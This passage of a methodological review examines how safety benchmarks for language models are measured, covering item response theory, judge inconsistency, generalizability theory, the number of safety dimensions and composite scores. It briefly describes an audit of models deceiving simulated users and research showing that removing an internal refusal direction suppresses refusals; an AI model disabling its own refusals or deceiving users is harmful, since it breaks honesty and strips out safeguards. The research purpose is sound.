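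If researchers reword every request in the same few ways, such as making each one more formal, they could instead adapt the IRT model that Zhang and colleagues used for translations, replacing language with the type of rewording. That wouldn't work for free paraphrases, because the first paraphrase of one request doesn't correspond to the first paraphrase of another.

The test would need a lot of data. With ten answers per wording and a pass rate near 70%, the difference between two wordings has a standard error of about 20 percentage points for one model. Averaging over ten models from each of two developers reduces the standard error of the difference between developers to about 9 points, before allowing for real variation among each developer's models. A single request would reveal only very large effects, so researchers would learn more by pooling the same type of rewording across many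 requests. The judge should grade every answer against the original request, so that rewording can affect only the model under test.

DIF could appear because one developer had trained its models on a benchmark's published wordings. Those models would do well on the original requests, and their scores would fall more than other models' scores when the wording changed. The DIF would be real, but the new wording would show more accurately how those models behave. Writing two new versions of each request, and comparing results on them with each other and with results on the original, would help to identify such cases.

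## Changes in the judge that look like changes in the model

A response matrix records a judge's verdicts, so a judge that treats one kind of harm differently can create a gap between domains even when the model behaves the same in both. Suppose a model answers 90% of both harassment and cybercrime requests safely. If the judge makes no mistakes about harassment but wrongly marks 22% of the safe cybercrime answers as unsafe, the model will score 90% on harassment and about 70% on cybercrime.

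The effect of such mistakes on an IRT analysis depends on their pattern. If the judge makes them equally often for every model, the cybercrime items will just look harder. If it makes them more often on responses written in the style of one developer's models, the items will show DIF between developers. Mistakes that recur throughout whole benchmarks can even look like a trait, as string matching may have done in the factor studies.

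Judges disagree much more about some harms than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge the same answers, all written by GPT-4o mini. The judges' safety verdicts matched 92% of the time on English answers about overt harms such as violence and crime, but 74% of the time on answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.60 for the first group and −0.04 for the second.

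The 74% agreement means little because most of the judges called nearly all of the advice safe, so their verdicts would often match by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A benchmark judged by Haiku 4.5 would show a serious weakness in GPT-4o mini in this domain, while most of the other judges would show almost none.

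### Twelve prompts for one judge

Even a single judge can give very different scores depending on its instructions. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 prompts. The prompts varied in whether they told it to check an answer claim by claim or assess it as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

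| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and role. Each model's largest change in that column averages 10.8 points, so a typical rewording moves the rate by less. The deliberate differences between prompts mattered less than the wording. Judging answers as a whole gave an average harmful rate of 13.6%, compared with 10.7% for judging claim by claim.

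Parts of the models' ranking changed too. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.89 across pairs of judge prompts. With six models, that means two prompts typically put about one of the 15 pairs of models in a different order. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, safer under two, and equally safe under one. The size of a gap can also change when its direction doesn't. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was about 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one prompt and 32 points above it under another.

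Most of this instability seems to come from copyright. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points on copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 in any other domain. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it could move the overall rate by about 9.9 points, while the six models' average rate varied by 11.9. This comparison is rough, because the published domain rates imply an overall average of about 9.4%, but the models' rates average 12.2%.

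Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether some answers, such as paraphrases of protected text, are harmful. The definition of harm may have made this worse. Under it, an answer is harmful if it gives specific, usable information that enables the harmful behaviour. This test makes sense for a cyberattack but is a poor fit for song lyrics. The results for cybercrime are more reassuring. The judge marked 15% of those answers harmful on average, and the rate varied by only 3.5 points across prompts. The rate for harassment didn't change at all, but this is weak evidence that the judge is consistent, because it marked essentially none of those answers harmful under any prompt.

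A second experiment also varied the judge model, and the average tau fell to 0.74. The paper reports that GLM-5 was a stricter judge than Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a harmful rate of 14.2% against 7.9%. But GLM-5 received only the third wording of each prompt, which tended to produce the highest rates in the main experiment. Sonnet's average on those wordings was 17.0%, so Sonnet appears to be the stricter judge. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt or judge is most accurate.

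### ASSERT: four safety concepts

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) varied other parts of the measurement as well as the judge. ASSERT, a Microsoft tool for auditing AI systems, keeps a written record of every measurement choice behind a score. In the main case study, a simulated user talks to a model for six turns, and a judge decides whether the model misled the user. The researchers collected 120 conversations from each of three models and had the same three models judge all of them. This table shows the percentage of conversations in which each judge found no deception.

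| Judge | GPT-5.5 under test | Opus 4.7 under test | Grok 4.3 under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.7 by 18 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and loses by 17 with Opus 4.7 as the judge. The row and column averages give the score we would expect in each cell if judges differed only in overall strictness. Each model scores 10 to 12 points above its expected score when it judges itself, which fits a preference for its own answers. For Grok 4.3, the difference could also be a ceiling effect, because it passes nearly everything as a judge.

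The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges gave GPT-5.5 overall scores only two points apart, but they gave different verdicts on 26 of its 120 conversations. The models' apparent weak spots also depend on the judge. With GPT-5.5 as judge, all three models did worst on false statements, but with Grok 4.3 they did worst on giving in to pressure over several turns. A developer that used only one of these judges could easily mistake the effect of the judge for a profile of the model.

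Fogliato and colleagues then ran a similar analysis on three more concepts: how models represent disability, how they respond to people in crisis, and whether they infer sensitive attributes such as religion. They changed the judge, the scoring rule, and the elicitation (the kind of situation the simulated user creates). Repeating an audit with the same settings changed the rate by only a few points.

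Different choices mattered for different concepts. For deception, the choice of judge had the largest effect, at 15 points. For crisis response, the rate differed by more than 30 points between worst-case and naturalistic conversations, and by 8 points between scoring rules. For sensitive attributes, no choice changed the rate by more than about 6 points. Models may really behave worse in worst-case conversations, so the effect of elicitation isn't measurement error in the way that two judges' disagreement about the same conversation is.

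The normal scoring rule fails a conversation if it violates any criterion. The alternative fails it only if it violates most of the criteria that apply. Under the normal rule, adding criteria can lower a score even if the conversations stay the same. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of ten criteria, and these errors are independent, it will fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of conversations that violate none of them. With five criteria, it would fail about 10%.

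### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory has a single error term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides that error among its sources and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in scores. On a safety benchmark, these sources include the items, their wordings, the judges and repeated runs.

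The most important terms for ranking models are interactions. If a judge is ten points too strict with every model, the ranking stays the same. If it is ten points too strict with only one developer's models, the ranking may change. Leaving out wordings and repeated runs for simplicity, the error variance in a comparison of models is

V(model × item) / items + V(model × judge) / judges + V(rest) / (items × judges)

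Reliability is V(model), the real variance between models, divided by the sum of V(model) and this error. Wordings and repeated runs would add similar error terms, each of which shrinks as the number of wordings or runs grows.

For example, suppose models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so V(model) is 100. Suppose also that differences in how judges score particular models have a standard deviation of 5 points, so V(model × judge) is 25, and that V(model × item) is 1,200 and V(rest) is 400. The last column shows the smallest difference between two models' scores that is significant at the 5% level, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

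| Items | Judges | Error variance | Reliability | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12 + 25 + 4 = 41 | 0.71 | 17.7 |
| 400 | 1 | 3 + 25 + 1 = 29 | 0.78 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 + 25 + 0 = 25 | 0.80 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 4 | 12 + 6.25 + 1 = 19.25 | 0.84 | 12.2 |

The second and fourth designs both need 400 verdicts per model, but four judges on 100 items do better than one judge on any number of items. The model-by-judge term doesn't depend on the number of items, so adding items can't reduce it, and this limits a single judge's reliability. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives this limit and measures it on tests of general answer quality. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the limit was 0.60 when Anand estimated the variances from nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current-generation judges.

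When judges picked the better of two answers instead of grading each one, the limit was 0.99, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. None of these tests concerns safety, where most verdicts are either safe or unsafe, so the limits for safety benchmarks may be quite different.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, did examine safety verdicts. Three judges graded 141 answers that four models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the judge's prompt affected each judge added 12.4%. The wording's average effect across judges contributed under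 0.5%. Zhang's main experiment had only one judge, so it can't separate the wording's average effect from its effect on that particular judge.

Ordinary margins of error don't account for differences between judges or prompts. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Messing simulated 95% confidence intervals that each used one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 comparisons. More data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on one judge's answer.

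The 43.8% applies to claims about how safe a set of answers is. It mostly cancels out in a ranking, because a judge's overall strictness affects all the models alike. Messing acknowledges that the analysis has no term for judges who treat models differently. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, leave out the same term in their audit of models on Norwegian safety scenarios. In that audit, the model under test explained more of the variation in scores than the judge did, with partial eta-squared values (a factor's share of the variance after excluding what the other factors explain) of 0.52 and 0.25. They argue that much of the judge's share cancels when they compare models, but they didn't measure how much.

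An interaction between judge and domain can distort the gap between a model's scores in two harm domains. A judge's general strictness cancels when an analyst compares one model's harassment and cybercrime scores, but extra strictness about cybercrime remains in the gap, even if the analyst adds more cybercrime requests. That extra strictness does cancel when the analyst compares two models' domain gaps, provided that the judge is equally strict about both models' cybercrime answers.

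### Item response theory for judges

IRT can also test a judge's consistency if the answers take the place of the test-takers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treated each version of the judge's prompt as an item. For answer j and prompt version p, the chance of a grade of at least k is

P(grade ≥ k) = σ(α_p(θ_j − β_pk))

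Here θ_j is the quality of the answer, α_p is the prompt version's discrimination, and β_pk is its difficulty for grade k. On a safety benchmark, θ_j would be how safe the answer is. If the judge is consistent, adding a typo or line break to its prompt or replacing a word with a synonym should hardly change α and β.

Choi and colleagues checked whether answers with the same grade were about equally close in θ under every version, allowing a coefficient of variation of 10%. They also required at least 70% of the variance in θ to come from differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. None of their seven judges met both standards on every task. On one image task, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 94% on the second measure, so a researcher who tested it with a single prompt would have thought it very reliable, but its coefficient of variation across versions was 132%.

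Because this method fits each judge separately, it doesn't put their strictness on a common scale. A many-facet Rasch model does. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. The log-odds that judge j gives a comment one grade instead of the grade below it are

θ − δ − α_j − τ − β_jm

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the survey question, α_j is how high the judge sets the bar for hatefulness, and τ is the threshold between the two grades. The last term shows how much judge j changes its standard when a comment targets group m. A nonzero β is *differential rater functioning*, the judge's version of DIF.

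Of the 126 combinations of judge and target group, 82 had a statistically significant β. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general strictness predicted. With almost 6,000 comments, even small effects can be significant. People's ratings can also depend on the group a comment targets, so a model that differs from the human raters isn't necessarily wrong.

The same statistical model would work for safety benchmarks, with harm domains, languages or wordings in place of the target groups. It would still need something like the human ratings that Sachdeva and Boudol used to fix θ and δ. Without an outside anchor, if every judge were too strict about cybercrime, the cybercrime answers would appear less safe than they are.

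### Separating the judge from the model

The simplest check is to have several judges grade the same saved answers. Any difference between their verdicts then can't come from the models that wrote the answers. It helps to choose judges from different developers. Anand found that open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for differences in how they used the scale.

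Saved answers are also useful when a judge changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay marking, found that all five judge version changes it tested shifted the judge's strictness by more than chance would explain. If a benchmark updates its judge between two releases of a model, the new release may look safer or less safe for that reason alone. Regrading the old answers with the new judge would reveal this. When grading is repeated, though, a service may return a stored verdict instead of running the judge again. This happened in 99.8% of Anand's first repeats and would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

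Researchers can also reword an answer without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did with the advice. Four judges gave matching safety verdicts across versions of the same answer at least 97% of the time, though they rarely called any of the advice unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched 85% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 78% of the time. Some of the changes in verdict may not have been mistakes, because some rewrites made a recommendation stronger or weaker, which could reasonably affect whether it is safe.

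If all the judges make the same mistake, only human labels will reveal it, and each domain and wording needs its own labels. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 5% of its data. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions. Across three languages it ranged only from 0.65 to 0.69, so the judge's reliability seems to vary more by type of request than by language.

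*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used human labels to check an apparent effect of rewording requests. Its judge saw the original harmful request with every answer, so the rewording couldn't influence the verdict directly. One person labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts: 75 in English, 55 in Chinese and 55 in a mix of languages. The judge and the labeller agreed on whether an answer gave harmful help with a kappa of 0.86, which makes a large judge effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. If the judge agreed with the labels on 90% of 55 answers, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

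Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. It is more useful to estimate two rates in each domain: the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, s, and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, f. If the judge marks a share u of all answers unsafe, the true share is

(u − f) / (s − f)

In the cybercrime example, u is 0.30, s is 1 and f is 0.22, which gives the correct share of unsafe answers, about 10%. But f has to be estimated from human labels. If people had labelled only 50 safe cybercrime answers, the 95% interval for f would allow a true share anywhere from 0 to 22%. With 500 labels, the range would be about 6% to 14%.

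## Why the studies disagree about the number of dimensions

Zhang and colleagues conclude from MultiJail that safety is "primarily unidimensional", meaning that models that refuse one kind of harm generally refuse the others. Stewart and colleagues conclude from HarmBench that one dimension isn't enough. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the tests the researchers chose, and HarmBench's copyright items probably explain much of the rest.

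Zhang and colleagues accept a single dimension if the first eigenvalue is more than 3 times the second. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail but only 3.31 on XSafety, which they call borderline. Stewart and colleagues instead tested whether extra dimensions improve predictions of hidden responses, and found that they do.

### A dominant dimension can leave room for others

Suppose half of a benchmark's items measure one trait and half measure another, and the two traits correlate at r. With enough items, the first eigenvalue is proportional to 1 + r and the second to 1 − r, so their ratio is about

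(1 + r) / (1 − r)

| Correlation between the two traits | Ratio of eigenvalues | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.451 | 2.6 | HarmBench, standard and copyright items |
| 0.500 | 3.0 | The cut-off |
| 0.536 | 3.3 | Would reproduce the XSafety ratio |
| 0.761 | 7.4 | Would reproduce the MultiJail ratio |
| 0.785 | 8.3 | HarmBench, standard and contextual items |

Two traits pass the 3-to-1 rule if they correlate at more than 0.5. Even with a correlation of 0.761, they share only 58% of their variance, so a model's position on one only roughly predicts its position on the other. The MultiJail ratio shows that one dimension is much larger than the next, but not that the next is negligible.

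HarmBench might pass the same rule. Its expected ratio is about 4.4, based on the numbers of standard, contextual and copyright items and the estimated correlations between their traits. This calculation assumes that items of each type are equally closely related, and it ignores noise, which would lower the ratio. Anyone could compute the actual ratio from the leaderboard's public data.

Nobody seems to have run the HarmBench test on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues predicted hidden answers, but every IRT model they compared gave each configuration a single θ for all kinds of harm. A separate θ for each harm category might improve the predictions despite the high ratio.

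They also report a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin value of 0.942, where values near 1 are best. This statistic measures whether variables share enough variance to make factor analysis worthwhile. Data with two strong factors can also produce a high value, so the result doesn't help to choose between one factor and two.

### The same data can give several counts

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight benchmarks and applied several criteria to the same models, which shows how much the number of dimensions depends on the criterion. Three of the criteria, including the permutation test, are versions of parallel analysis, which keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would produce at the same rank.

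| Criterion | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis of benchmark scores, using principal components | 2 |
| Parallel analysis of benchmark scores, using minimum-residual factors | 3 |
| CFI above 0.95 | 3 |
| BIC, individual items | 2 |
| AIC, individual items | Still improving at 4 |
| Prediction of held-out models, individual items | Still improving at 4 |
| Permutation test, individual items | At most 22 |

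They treat 22 dimensions as an upper bound, since permutation tests count too many when items far outnumber models. They also note that the principal-components version of these tests tends to keep too few.

Even BIC depends on what is counted as the sample, because its penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the sample size. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count their 134 models, which is the usual convention for their method. If they had counted all 677,370 responses, the same likelihoods would give the lowest BIC with one dimension. Stewart and colleagues count responses, but their conclusion doesn't depend on this choice, because counting their 81 models would still favour three dimensions over one.

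Predicting new data avoids the problem, but it only shows whether a second dimension improves predictions, and people often want to know whether that dimension matters. With enough responses, even a very small second dimension will reliably improve predictions. Its importance depends on how often it would change a decision about a model, which none of these criteria measures.

### The benchmarks ask for different things

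One good explanation for some of the disagreement is that HarmBench includes copyright items, while none of MultiJail's 18 harm categories covers copyright. On the full HarmBench, a three-trait model had a log-loss 0.064 lower than the best one-trait model. Without the copyright items, adding a second trait lowered the log-loss by only 0.015.

Removing them leaves a difference between standard and contextual items. MultiJail's requests are mostly short questions without a background passage, like HarmBench's standard items. The closest comparison would use only HarmBench's 199 standard items, but Stewart and colleagues didn't test whether those need more than one dimension. If one dimension is enough, the two studies would agree about short, direct requests, and the extra dimensions would be specific to particular tasks.

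XSafety fits this explanation too, since it includes manipulative instructions as well as ordinary harmful questions. A model that is good at refusing the questions could still be bad at resisting the manipulation.

Models also differ on MultiJail in ways that a single trait can't capture, but these differences involve languages. Grok was least safe in English, while many GPT configurations were least safe in Swahili or Javanese. If models differed only in θ, and languages only in difficulty, every model should be least safe in the same language, apart from chance. Zhang and colleagues' IRT model accounts for these differences with the shifts δ. The shifts are consistent across settings of the same model, differing by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.377 between different models with similar overall rates of unsafe answers. Their "unidimensional" result is about kinds of harm, while their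 IRT model uses ten numbers to describe each configuration across languages.

### High pass rates

A second dimension could be harder to detect on MultiJail because high pass rates leave few failures to analyse. The configurations tested on MultiJail answered safely between 72% and 98% of the time, while the models tested on HarmBench passed 67% of items on average. Having ten answers per request partly makes up for the small number of failures.

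Zhang and colleagues checked whether high refusal rates had made the data look closer to one-dimensional than they are. They fitted a model with one trait and calculated Yen's Q3, the correlation between pairs of requests that the trait leaves unexplained. Q3 averaged 0.027 for requests in the same harm category and 0.004 for requests in different ones. They compared these averages with the usual cut-off of 0.2 and concluded that the categories add little to the single trait.

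However, that cut-off applies to single pairs of items, and small correlations add up over a whole category. If 20 requests have an average leftover correlation of 0.027, about a third of the leftover variation in their average score is shared rather than specific to single requests (20 × 0.027 / (1 + 19 × 0.027) ≈ 0.36). The check makes large category effects unlikely but doesn't rule out moderate ones.

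Their other check points more clearly towards differences between models. For each configuration, they ranked the 18 categories from least to most safely answered, then measured how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.465. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of rankings.

Under a Rasch model with a single trait, all configurations should rank the categories in nearly the same order, but their rankings agreed only weakly. Privacy requests were the safest category for almost every configuration, while the position of harassment varied widely. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the weak agreement, since each configuration gave an average of at least 1,750 answers per category. Some of it could come from items with different discriminations, which let the order change as θ rises, and ranks can change a lot when the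 categories' safe rates are close. Zhang and colleagues cite the weak agreement as evidence that models don't simply refuse everything, but they don't discuss how it fits with their single dimension.

### One answer or ten

Random variation in answers makes a shared trait harder to detect, as Zhang and colleagues' simulation showed, and so lowers the eigenvalue ratio. MultiJail had ten answers per request and XSafety only one, so the drop in the ratio from 7.37 on MultiJail to 3.31 on XSafety may have little to do with the benchmarks' content. One could check this by keeping one randomly chosen answer to each MultiJail request and computing the ratio again. If it falls to about 3, the number of answers per request explains the difference.

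The HarmBench audit also had one answer per item, but chance is a poor explanation for its result. If answers vary independently, the noise in one copyright item doesn't help predict the response to another. This noise makes hidden responses harder for every IRT model to predict, and would tend to conceal a second dimension rather than create one.

### Which models are in the pool

A study can detect a dimension only if the models it tests differ on it. If every model had memorised the same famous texts, memorisation couldn't make their scores on copyright items differ. HELM's models vary in how much text they have memorised, ranging from small open-weight models such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5. MultiJail's 16 models come from five developers and include none of the small open-weight models that recall little text. The results therefore depend on both the benchmark and the models tested, as Spagliardi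 and colleagues warn about item parameters.

A few unusual models can also create a dominant dimension. The eight Grok configurations without reasoning had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole pool, and they gave unsafe answers to many kinds of request. Any two requests that these configurations fail and the others pass will correlate, even if the other models show no correlation between them. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much Grok contributes to the 7.37.

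### Test-takers that are not independent

The 61 MultiJail configurations come from only 16 models, and different sampling settings of one model give almost the same θ.

Zhang and colleagues refitted their IRT model using only one configuration of each of the 16 models. The ranking by θ correlated at 0.993 with the ranking from the full fit, and no model moved by more than one place. Theft still had the highest τ of any category. The θ estimates changed by 0.58 on average, but almost all by the same amount, so the change was mainly a shift in the zero point of the scale.

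This is good evidence that the repeated settings didn't distort the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the number of dimensions, because the published refit includes no factor analysis of the 16 models. The two fits also share many answers, so they can agree closely even if a different set of 16 models would give another result.

Duplicating every model's responses the same number of times doesn't change the correlations between items, so it wouldn't inflate the eigenvalue ratio, but it does make the estimates look more certain than they are. Sixteen models can differ along at most 15 dimensions, however often each one answers, and the averages for five developers can differ along at most four.

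Dependence is a bigger problem for methods that compare real eigenvalues with random ones. In random data with p items and n independent test-takers, the largest eigenvalue is about

(1 + √(p/n))²

With HarmBench's 398 items and 81 models, this gives about 10. If the 81 models provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, the figure should be about 17. Stewart and colleagues' random matrices assume that all 81 are independent, but the pool includes DeepSeek-R1 both with and without its reasoning hidden, and 21 models from OpenAI. Some of the eigenvalues above their cut-off may reflect families of similar models. Those families are real, but a habit shared by one company's models isn't necessarily a trait on which models in general differ.

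The prediction test has a related weakness. Stewart and colleagues hid individual responses, so an IRT model could predict a hidden response partly from the responses of closely related AI models. This can help the three-trait model only where related models share a profile across standard, contextual and copyright items. That limits the problem, but one large developer's unusual policy on copyright could still contribute to the three-trait model's gain.

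Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a stricter test by hiding whole models, and a second dimension still improved the predictions. But they assigned models to groups at random, so the relatives of a hidden model usually remained in the data used for fitting. Of their 192 models, 36 are from Alibaba, and seven developers account for 122. Counting by developer understates the overlap, because the pool includes versions of Meta's Llama that Nous Research and Nvidia trained further. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared repeated answers from 16 services, they found two catalogue entries that appeared to run the same model under different names.

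The strictest test would be to hide all of one developer's models at once and compare predictions made with one, two and three dimensions. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of split to test τ, but none of these studies used it to count dimensions.

### What small pools do to the estimates

IRT software was developed for human testing, where test-takers are numerous and their abilities often roughly follow a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how well it works for language models, which are fewer and often fall into clusters. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated responses under three common IRT models, and checked how reliably four estimation tools recovered the rankings, predicted performance and item parameters. The study covered 18,000 simulation conditions.

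The two classical tools are marginal maximum likelihood, which estimates the item parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of θ, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many samples of all the parameters from their posterior distribution. The other two, variational inference and a "pseudo-Siamese" neural network, scale better to large benchmarks. The network estimates the models' traits and the items' parameters in two separate branches. Zhou, Huang and colleagues use this network in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) and point out that models' abilities need not follow a normal distribution.

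Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods can become too slow to use on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few models or their abilities are far from normally distributed.

Both problems could affect the studies here. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference on 81 models, and Zhang and colleagues used it on 61 configurations. MultiJail's pool also has the kind of uneven distribution that Jiang and colleagues warn about, because Grok's non-reasoning configurations are far below the rest.

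Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood on a larger pool, with priors to stabilise it. Without those priors, most of the 2PL fits stopped at the software's iteration limit. On several benchmarks, a four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model it contains, which can't happen if the software has found the best values. The HarmBench audit's 2PL failed in a similar way, so the slower method doesn't always prevent such failures.

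Adding models reduces errors in item parameters slowly, because these errors usually shrink only with the square root of the number of independent test-takers. Going from 61 to 192 models would reduce them by about 44%, but this is optimistic for AI benchmarks, since many of the added models would be related to one another. If the 61 models are equivalent to only 16 independent ones, the errors are nearly twice as large as a sample of 61 would suggest.

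Spagliardi and colleagues had results for 29 models on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark with 11,435 questions. They set ten models aside for testing and used the other 19 to estimate the item parameters. They then used those parameters to choose the most informative questions for each test model. After 3,000 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from the full benchmark, compared with 0.97 for 3,000 random questions. Poor estimates of discrimination could easily explain the lower correlation, although a biology benchmark with the same number of models didn't have this problem.

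Estimates for single items, such as discriminations and τ, are therefore the most at risk of error. Rankings of models are more reliable when each model answers hundreds of items and θ stays close to the pass rate. The HarmBench audit's most trustworthy evidence on the number of dimensions comes from comparing Rasch models, which have no discriminations to estimate and still predicted much better with three traits than with one.

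### One refusal direction inside a model

Zhang and colleagues also cite research on the internal activations of language models as independent confirmation that safety has one dimension. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the open-weight models they studied depended on a single direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations. Removing this direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse even harmless requests. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues later reported that the direction works across languages.

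As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, Pan and colleagues (2025) later found smaller safety directions alongside a dominant one, and Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) found that several directions can control refusal. But even if every model had exactly one refusal direction, a benchmark could still need several dimensions.

A direction inside a model concerns how that model produces a refusal, whereas a dimension in a response matrix concerns how models differ from one another. Suppose every model refuses when a single internal signal exceeds 1. In model A, harassment requests raise the signal to 1.5 and cybercrime requests raise it to 0.5. In model B, these values are swapped. Both models refuse through the same mechanism, but one θ per model can't describe how they differ, because A refuses only the harassment requests and B refuses only the cybercrime requests.

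Conversely, the response matrix could have one dimension even if models had a separate mechanism for each kind of harm. This would happen if developers who invest more in safety training strengthened all of the mechanisms together.

In MultiJail, models differ a lot in which language is their least safe, which we wouldn't expect if a shared refusal direction across languages implied a single dimension. This comparison is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues tested the models through their developers' services and didn't examine their internals. Copyright items also illustrate the gap between a shared direction and a single dimension, because a model's memory of the text can affect the result as well as any refusal mechanism.

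Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by measuring how strongly each kind of harmful request activates the refusal direction in each of many open-weight models. If the activations for harassment, cybercrime and other harms rise and fall together across models, that would support a single dimension, whereas if some models respond strongly to one harm and others to another, the shared direction would be compatible with several dimensions.

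## What can be combined into one safety score

People who buy, release or regulate language models often want one safety number, even if models differ along several dimensions. Whether such a number needs a single dimension depends on what kind of score it is. In a *reflective* score, the items are effects of one trait, so each of them reflects it. In a *formative* index, the parts define the score:

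reflective: item = λθ + ε

formative: index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here λ is the item's loading on the trait θ, ε is noise, and each w is the weight someone gave to a part x.

A cost-of-living index is formative. The cost of living doesn't cause rent, food prices and fares to move together, and rents can rise while food prices fall. Leaving out rent would change what the index measures. But dropping one of 20 similar harassment requests from a reflective test only makes the estimate of θ slightly less precise.

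The items in a reflective test should correlate because the same trait affects them all, but the parts of an index can be unrelated or even conflict. Evidence that safety is not a single dimension is therefore no objection to a safety index. Anyone choosing between a model that scores well on bias benchmarks and one that scores well on cybercrime benchmarks has to weigh the two, and an index makes the weights explicit. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes.

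A combined safety index can't show that models differ in a single trait. If a new release scores 3 points higher, its developer can't conclude that it refuses harmful requests more consistently, because the gain might come from the bias questions. The index can also stay the same when large changes in its components cancel out. This may be common, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes recent studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

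Under Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's definition of validity, a formative index doesn't measure anything, because no attribute causes its parts to vary. Kane's approach allows the index to be defended as useful for a particular decision, but the defence has to justify the weights. Statisticians can base the weights of a cost-of-living index on household spending, and its parts are all measured in money. Safety scores have no common unit, so someone has to decide how many points on bias are worth a point on weapons.

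### Duplicate tests act as weights

Suppose model A is cautious and model B is more permissive. A refuses more harmful requests, and B answers more harmless ones.

| Score | Model A | Model B | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| Harmless requests answered | 60% | 75% | −15 |
| Mean of one harm test and one over-refusal test | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Mean of three overlapping harm tests and one over-refusal test | 86% | 79% | 7.5 |

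The models tie in the third row and A leads clearly in the fourth, although neither model's behaviour has changed. If w is the harm tests' share of the total weight, A's lead is 15w − 15(1 − w) = 30w − 15 points. Adding two harm tests raised w from 1/2 to 3/4, so refusing harmful requests now counts three times as much as answering harmless ones, although nobody decided that it should.

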